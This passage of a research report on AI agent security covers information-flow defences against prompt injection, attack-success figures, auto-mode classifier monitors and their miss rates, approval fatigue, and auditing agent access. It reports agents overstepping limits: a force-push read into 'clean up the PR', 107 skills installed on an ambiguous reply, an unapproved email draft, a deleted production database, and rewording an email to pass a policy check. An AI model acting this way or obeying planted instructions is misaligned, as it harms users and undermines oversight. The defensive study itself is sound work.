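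Labels also have to survive mixing. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use a simple rule: only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. If the summary draws on a sales record and a personnel record, its permitted readers might be

{employee, manager, Alice} ∩ {employee, manager, personnel office} = {employee, manager}.

Alice has dropped out, so the interpreter would refuse to send her the summary. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* the set of people a message would reach, the message may go only when

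*R* ⊆ *S*.

Trust works the other way round. A single untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted.

### What the labels cost

The original tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks also used to test Progent. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that hide tools or mark untrusted text, with a modest drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) re-examines the two attacks that AgentDojo recorded as successes. One was a scoring error, triggered by an accurate quotation from hotel reviews. In the other, the user told the agent to pay a bill according to a document that the attacker had tampered with.

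Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two newer models. With the policy checks off, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5, but with the checks on, it completed only 18 of 48 with either model. None of the 588 attacks that ran to the end succeeded with the checks on, and 5 of 622 did with them off. Separating planning from reading therefore stopped most attacks, and the checks that stopped the rest reduced the number of completed runs by nearly half.

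Two of those five attacks show why the separation isn't enough by itself. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model, which couldn't see the file, wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in it, so whoever wrote the file could control the agent.

An agent that can't read before it plans has trouble with tasks like "do what my manager's email asks". Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent finds. The steps depended on it in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks.

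The paper's own system, Fides, handles some of these tasks by letting the planning model see results as they arrive. When a result is less trusted or more confidential than the conversation so far, Fides stores it under a name and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the name to a tool without seeing the result. It can also have an isolated model answer a yes-or-no question about the result. For example, it can find out whether an email requests a meeting and then decide whether to create a calendar entry. Text planted in the email could cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't pass new instructions to the planning model, which receives only a yes or no.

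Zhou and Zhang point out that restricting the form of an answer does not establish that whoever gave it had the authority to do so. For example, a workflow might accept only a yes or no from some source on whether a draft is approved for external release. That answer still determines whether confidential data leaves the organisation, even if the source had no authority to approve the release.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides in 2025 with GPT-4o, without using the yes-or-no restriction. An ordinary agent suffered 152 successful attacks. Fides suffered 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on, after the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. The share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking varied a good deal:

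| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Fides recovered some of the performance lost to the checks in every area except travel, where the policies already allowed most actions and GPT-4o struggled with the stored names. The security result is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, and a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use.

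### Where the guarantees stop

Fides tracks data that an agent copies or transforms, but not what an onlooker can infer from the agent's choices. If an assistant writes to Alice only when the records show a loss, any message from it reveals the loss, whatever the message says. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every outside action after the agent has read something secret.

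CaMeL tries to track choices that depend on secrets, but Garby and colleagues found two leaks. CaMeL labels a value as secret when a secret condition leads the program to change it, but not when the condition leads the program to leave it alone, although the unchanged value reveals just as much. The second leak is in the ordinary code around the interpreter, which retries after a refusal. Each refusal can reveal one small fact, and nothing limits how many of these facts accumulate.

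The proposed alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label from start to finish. Its main guarantee, noninterference, is that changing the secret inputs does not change the probabilities of what an outsider can observe, except through whether the program finishes. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the program that actually runs the agent. Unlike the Fides proof, it also covers agents that write and run new code.

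An agent built in LLMbda completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. It did this with an explicit exception called endorsement, which lets a plan declare that certain untrusted data may influence a decision. Both successful attacks again used the tampered payment document. The user had told the agent to pay what the document said, so the plan endorsed it. Without endorsement the attack fails, but so does every honest request to pay what a document says. A label can record that a bill came from outside the company, but not whether the company owes the money. The proof also holds only if developers have labelled their sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

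CaMeL can also fail when one agent sends instructions to another. Suppose the assistant and the reviewing agent in the report task both run CaMeL. The assistant's planning model never receives the draft, but its program may paste the draft into the instruction it sends to the reviewer. The reviewer's planning model treats that instruction as coming from its user, so it treats the sentence about Bob as a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and produced it with three agents that each ran CaMeL correctly. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to boundary laundering on some request if one of their tools returns untrusted data.

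Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One is the instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads and which may not contain anything derived from a tool. The other is the draft with its labels, which only the receiving agent's program can fetch. Peters-Gill and colleagues made 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The proof covers agents arranged in a tree, where each has a single parent, but not agents that communicate as equals or share a memory. The software is built on CaMeL's interpreter and has inherited the hole that Garby and colleagues found.

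### Do better models make this unnecessary?

Meta offered the Rule of Two as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Some models now come close in tests. In the multi-agent experiment, attacks on GPT-4.1 without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time, while none of the 949 attacks on the newer GPT-5.5 did. If models stop following planted instructions, there is little reason to use an architecture that makes ordinary tasks fail.

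The strongest evidence for this view comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs tested the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, in the versions available on 17 July 2026. It used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

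| Product and setting | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

In auto mode and Auto-review, software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without this review, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. But not every leading model resists attacks this well. In Full Access mode, GPT-5.6 Sol fell for almost one attack in five, even at its highest reasoning setting.

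The comparison has some limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. The attackers tuned their scenarios to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the table.

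A result of zero is compatible with a real risk. If each attack works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, that makes a success rate above roughly 0.4% unlikely. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten different attacks. Counting each scenario once, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could still work at least once in ten runs. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, whereas a real attacker can look for a different kind and keep trying. At a success rate of 0.09%, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success.

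Willison has long argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will search for the remaining 1%. When an Anthropic employee suggested that the company could have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any reviewer could catch harmful outside software that an agent installs as an apparently normal part of its work, and he preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition, reported in March 2026, in which attackers had some success against every leading model they tried. The competition took place before the July models, so it doesn't contradict the newer result, but its attackers could adapt their attacks.

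Microsoft recommends assuming that a model's mistake or an attacker's instruction could make an agent do anything it can do for its user. This is a sound basis for deciding what an agent should be able to reach, because a low rate of successful attacks doesn't measure how much harm one of them would do. An organisation might reasonably accept a rate of 0.09% for an agent that edits a hobby website and refuse it for one that can pay invoices.

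Good models and information-flow control also catch different problems. A careful model might detect that a bill looks forged, which a label can't show. If a model is fooled into trying to send a personnel record to Alice, a correct label on the record still blocks the message.

Better models also reduce how much the architecture interferes with tasks. Fides completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance work and found that running it on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Adding the protected channel between agents lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point.

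## Does asking the user for approval keep an agent safe?

Several of these designs leave their hardest decisions to a person. In Progent and MiniScope, a person has to approve extra access, and Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent with all three risky properties. In most products, supervision means an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow a specific action before the agent takes it. An approval can permit a sensitive operation that the grant already provides for or, as Zhou and Zhang note, expand the grant.

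Approval prompts are appealing because they let the user judge a specific action, when whoever writes a grant has to guess in advance what the agent will need. The employee also knows what she meant by her request, which no policy fully records. If the report assistant asks to send the records to Bob, she can refuse. But this protects her only if she reads the prompt and can tell from it what the action will do.

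### Approval fatigue

A coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and nearly every request is harmless. Someone who has approved 200 routine commands has learned that approving is almost always right and that reading each request takes time. The resulting loss of attention, called approval fatigue, is similar to the way people click through cookie notices.

According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of its requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for a task. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the approval rate for single actions at 93%.

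Many users avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything.

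If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. A better test of whether people are reading is to show them a command that nobody should approve.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers, paid by a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

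The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the setting in which a model reviews Claude Code's actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts follow from that:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

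If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. Those six were just 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the testers would have been a poor backup for it.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. Fatigue would produce this pattern. But unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, some of the fall could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

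People may be more careful with their own work than the result suggests, because the testers had no files or customers of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and it was obvious, so the figures may not hold for subtler cases. Anthropic was also studying a product that it was about to make the default. Its comparison leaves out how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a reviewer that refuses everything will catch every dangerous command. Even so, the gap is very wide. If people caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still catch only 54%. Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

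Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm occurred in each session and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

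### What outside researchers found

Most independent evidence on approval habits is self-reported. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%.

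In a survey of developers, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't show what caused the difference.

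Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied real decisions in a related task, reviewing code that agents submit to public projects. Between reviewers' early and later reviews, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this pattern better than reviewers learning that agents' code was good.

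Even an attentive user may not learn enough from a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. In 80, the paper attributes the problem partly to automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Some reports involved both.

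*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts help. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction then leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the problem is where the file's contents came from.

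Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
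| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether stating the combined effect also helped. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a session of about 20 minutes that left little time for fatigue. At 33 seconds each, a hundred such prompts would take 55 minutes.

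### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented auto mode as a safer choice for people who would otherwise turn off approval prompts, but still advised them to use it in isolated environments. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

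Some actions go ahead without review. Reading a file changes nothing, and a person can inspect edits to project files afterwards and undo them. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to a classifier, which is a language model that decides whether to allow each one. Anthropic describes the process like this:

1. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results that tools return.
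2. A fast first stage answers yes or no to blocking the action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage looks at the same material and reasons through it. It checks the action against rules on what to block, then exceptions, then what the user authorised.
4. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach.
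5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. If it is running with no user to ask, it stops.

The classifier isn't given the agent's explanations because a persuasive one might lead it to make a bad decision. Withholding tool results also keeps instructions planted in them from reaching it. But without this information, the classifier can't determine, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel a job looked up the job's number or made it up.

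Anthropic's March 2026 figures show what the second stage gains and loses:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks, but it more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. About nine of the 52 overreaching actions (17%) got through, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Anthropic has since worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to strengthen the classifier, cutting the share of synthetic attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

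Vague requests are much harder for auto mode. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it in April on 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, extent or risk open. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. It doesn't send some kinds of action to its classifier, and these made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Of the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so they don't see their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%.

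### What does "clean up the PR" authorise?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the user as having consented to it. One user had told the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a project. The classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which replaces a branch on the shared server with the agent's version and can erase other people's work.

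The agent's decision to force-push is partly defensible. Cleaning up a pull request often means combining several untidy changes into one, and if the old version is already on the server, publishing the new one requires a force-push. A developer who works alone on the branch may have expected that. But if a colleague has added changes to the branch, a force-push could destroy them, and nothing in the developer's instruction suggests that she wanted this. Her instruction is the same in both cases, so the agent has to find out who else uses the branch or ask her.

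It seems reasonable to read an instruction as covering the ordinary means to its goal, much as the law recognises implied authority. Asking becomes more worthwhile as the possible harm grows. If *p* is the chance that the user didn't mean to allow an action, *h* the harm if she didn't and *c* the cost of interrupting her, the agent should ask when

*p* × *h* > *c*.

Correcting a typo in a pull request's description could do so little harm that asking the user first is pointless, but even a small doubt is reason enough to ask before a force-push to a shared branch. Each unnecessary prompt takes a few seconds of the user's time and makes the next one easier to ignore.

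Anthropic gives its classifier a stricter rule: anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. The classifier fails when it finds apparent approval and doesn't check what that approval covers. An earlier approval of a similar action can also mislead it. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

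Agents can also mistake an ambiguous reply for approval. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that recommended some add-on skills six hours after a decision not to go ahead with them. The researcher in charge replied "Continué", meaning "go on". The agent said it would install the skills "with your approval" and installed 107 of them, starting in the same turn, so the researcher had no time to object.

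A product may also infer consent when the user expects it to ask. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A draft is easy to delete, but users who wanted a prompt every time had no way to get one, because the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

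### Where a person's judgement helps

One option is to ask for approval only before irreversible actions. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Users should pay more attention to each prompt if they see fewer of them, but how much more is unclear, since Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that an agent that has used up its budget should send its owner one combined request instead of many separate prompts, though they haven't tested this.

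An approval can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change, so a system should check that the approval still applies before sending it. Making an action reversible, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion, is often safer than asking the user to approve it.

Approving plans makes better use of what people know, because a developer who doesn't understand a long shell command can still tell whether a plan is what she wanted. The developers in the survey most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), compared with 34% who had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. This may explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans, though a plan can be wrong without being dangerous.

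Plans also leave out whatever the agent decides later. No plan for the PocketOS agent's routine job would have mentioned deleting the production database. Approving a plan therefore protects the user much more when something outside the model enforces it, as MiniScope does. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, because otherwise an agent may continue in a direction that the user thought she had rejected.

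Lasting rules appear to let people decide once and avoid later prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

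| | A prompt for every action | A model decides when to prompt | The user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between users' own rules and prompting for every action remained reliable. No real money or data was at stake, and people may have welcomed some of the overreach. For example, about 90% of those prompted about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved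 the call.

In the middle group, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved 46% of them. A model that refers doubtful actions to a person therefore stops only those the person rejects. Software that turns repeated approvals into lasting rules has a similar weakness because people may approve requests out of fatigue rather than preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn.

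Having a model review commands instead of the user avoids approval fatigue, but a model that reads only the command can miss the same problems a person would. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same two-word clean-up command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command uses. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and gives a reviewing model a short report of what happened. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the sandbox to its earlier state and tells the agent why the model rejected the command.

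Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on a set of tasks they built themselves, in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six other systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the test doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. A sandbox can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

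For coding agents, the evidence favours using a sandbox and an automated reviewer for routine steps, while a person approves the plan and the few irreversible actions. Agents that handle mail or money can't rely on a sandbox as much, and apart from Yan's experiment there is little evidence about the people who supervise these agents. Users would also need to be able to see and adjust what the automated reviewer decides for them. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 usually offered a choice between frequent prompts and automated review that users could barely see or control.

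## How is an agent's access audited and withdrawn?

Organisations need to audit both everything an agent could do and what it did. A review of credentials can find tokens that nobody has used, which don't appear in a log of actions. The log is still needed because a list of permissions doesn't show which ones an agent has used. At PocketOS, a review before April 2026 could have turned up the token that an agent later used to delete the company's database, while a log of the agent's actions could only have shown the deletion afterwards.

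### Reviewing what an agent could do

An access review starts with an inventory. Okta, an identity-software company, asks in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) where an organisation's agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from four other countries, recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. Systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry.

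Microsoft recommends that each agent have a named owner and a written purpose. A reviewer can then question the owner and check the agent's permissions against the purpose. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, says he first checks whether an agent has its own identity or works with its user's permissions. If it uses its user's permissions, its access varies by user, and the reviewer has to check every user's access. Scott would also involve the people responsible for the data, because security staff often don't know whether a dataset suits a task.

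Suppose the report assistant has been running for six months. A review of its permissions might look like this:

| Permission held | Last used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yesterday | Renew for three months |
| Read the personnel folder | Never | Remove |
| Use an outside analysis service | Five months ago, in a trial | Remove |
| Send mail to anyone | Yesterday, to Alice | Narrow to Alice |

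Comparing permissions held with permissions used is a convenient shortcut, but it can mislead. If *H* is the set of permissions an agent holds, *U* the set it has used and *N* the set its purpose requires, then

unused permissions = *H* \ *U*, while unnecessary permissions = *H* \ *N*.

A reviewer can't tell whether a permission is necessary just from whether it is used. An agent may need an unused permission for a job that happens once a year. Regular use doesn't establish need either, especially with agents, which often call tools that a task doesn't need. A reviewer who removes only unused permissions therefore leaves in place the unnecessary ones that the agent still uses.

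An expiry date is a safe default because access ends unless someone renews it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations not to let agents delegate without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. Expiry can also cause problems when nobody is responsible for the credential. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, a network administrator describes a major outage that began when an agent was using an expired credential. Nobody knew about the credential until systems failed, and the company kept almost no audit trail for non-human accounts.

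### What companies report

The administrator was answering a survey by 1Password, which sells software for managing credentials. The company surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. Help Net Security reports that 71% said their agents could access sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents accessed data they weren't approved to use, and across the survey they accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. Among developers, 40% gave agents access that continued after the task ended.

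A third of the developers who use agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities with too much privilege. Non-human identities also include ordinary programs with their own accounts, so the figure may include incidents that didn't involve agents.

Respondents disagreed about who is accountable when an agent causes harm, and 65% thought it should be someone other than the person who is responsible now. Five per cent said the agent was accountable. Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, would hold responsible whoever authorised the access, regardless of who typed the prompt. This is a management rule, not a statement of legal liability, and it requires a record of who authorised what. It also matches a product 1Password is developing, which links each credential to an agent and to the person who approved it.

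Other industry surveys suggest that many companies couldn't carry out a proper access review. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were allowed to do. A company without an inventory can only guess how much excess access its agents have, so the percentages in these surveys are rough. An academic review by Surapani and colleagues, which excluded vendors' marketing, similarly concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated and contest them afterwards.

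### Reconstructing what an agent did

Suppose the report assistant has sent the report to Bob. The company's log might contain either of these entries:

| Field | Sparse entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32 | 14:32 |
| Account or agent | office-automation | report-assistant |
| User | | employee-4821 |
| Grant | | G-207: send the reviewed report to Alice, until 15:10 |
| Tool | Mail service | Send email |
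| Arguments | | To Bob, with version 3 of the report |
| Approval | | employee-4821 at 14:20, for Alice only |
| Result | Success | Accepted for delivery |

The sparse entry shows only that something using a shared account sent a message at 14:32. An investigator can't tell from it whether a person or an agent sent the message, who received it or whether anyone had allowed it. The full entry identifies the agent and the employee it was acting for. It also shows that the message broke the terms of the grant and that the employee had approved a different recipient.

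Many companies apparently keep sparse log entries. In a survey published in March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that more than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish an AI agent's actions from a human's. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that an attacker who takes over a trusted agent produces log entries that look legitimate, which delays detection.

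The grant number shows which delegation an action belonged to, which the other fields can't. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, all within a short time and for the same user. If the user had given the agent two tasks, the five actions could be divided between them in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the same log would fit every one. Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk, prove that ordinary logs can't in general be used to identify the delegation behind an action, because nothing in the logs depends on it.

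Session numbers don't solve this, since a retry or a sub-agent may start a new session. In one of Mishra and Sharad's simulated workflows, the actions under a typical delegation were spread across 35 unconnected traces, and in another across 55, though a third workflow kept them together. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between the agent and its tools that adds a delegation number to every call, and a link to any earlier delegation from which the current one came. The gateway sets the number because an agent could supply a false one. It can't record calls that bypass it, such as a request an agent sends directly with a stray token.

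When several agents are involved, the log also has to show what each one contributed. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, records the whole chain from the person to the final agent and distinguishes the agent that chose an action from the one that carried it out. When the chain spans more than one company, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records consistent.

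A single missing log field can make a rule impossible to check. If a company requires approval for outgoing mail but doesn't log approvals, an auditor can't tell whether its agents complied, however many other entries the log has. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the message that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or found wording that got past the check.

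### Protecting the log

An agent with enough access can alter the evidence an audit relies on. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it.

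Cryptography can make tampering detectable. In a hash chain, each entry *eᵢ* comes with a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

Changing one log entry changes its fingerprint and every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so stronger systems also sign the entries with a key that the agent can't reach. Nian and colleagues report that one such system, Aegis, checked each tool call and wrote a signed record with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model usually takes to respond. A delay that small is a poor reason to leave logs unprotected. But Aegis records the agent that made the call more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. A signature also can't correct an entry that was wrong when the system wrote it.

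In February, Booth and colleagues asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. Recording intent is much harder than recording actions.

### Why a record of actions doesn't explain them

The full log entry shows that the assistant emailed Bob outside its grant, but not why. The assistant might have followed a planted instruction, confused two contacts or misread the employee's request, and all three would produce the same entry. Mishra and Sharad accept this limit and leave questions of intent out of their system.

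*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, like the one at PocketOS, but it is still generated text and may leave out what influenced the choice. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests watching for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. It also warns that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt again, so an investigator can't rely on rerunning the task to find out what happened.

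Keeping a record of everything the agent read would help more. An investigator could then find the sentence about Bob and run the task many times with and without it. If the agent wrote to Bob only when the sentence was present, planted text would be the likely cause.

A log of everything an assistant reads compromises privacy because it copies the company's records, and the people who maintain the log may have no right to see the originals. At NordLayer, a coding assistant repeatedly read a file of production passwords, and a complete log would have stored the passwords again each time. Full logs are also large and repetitive, which makes important events harder to find.

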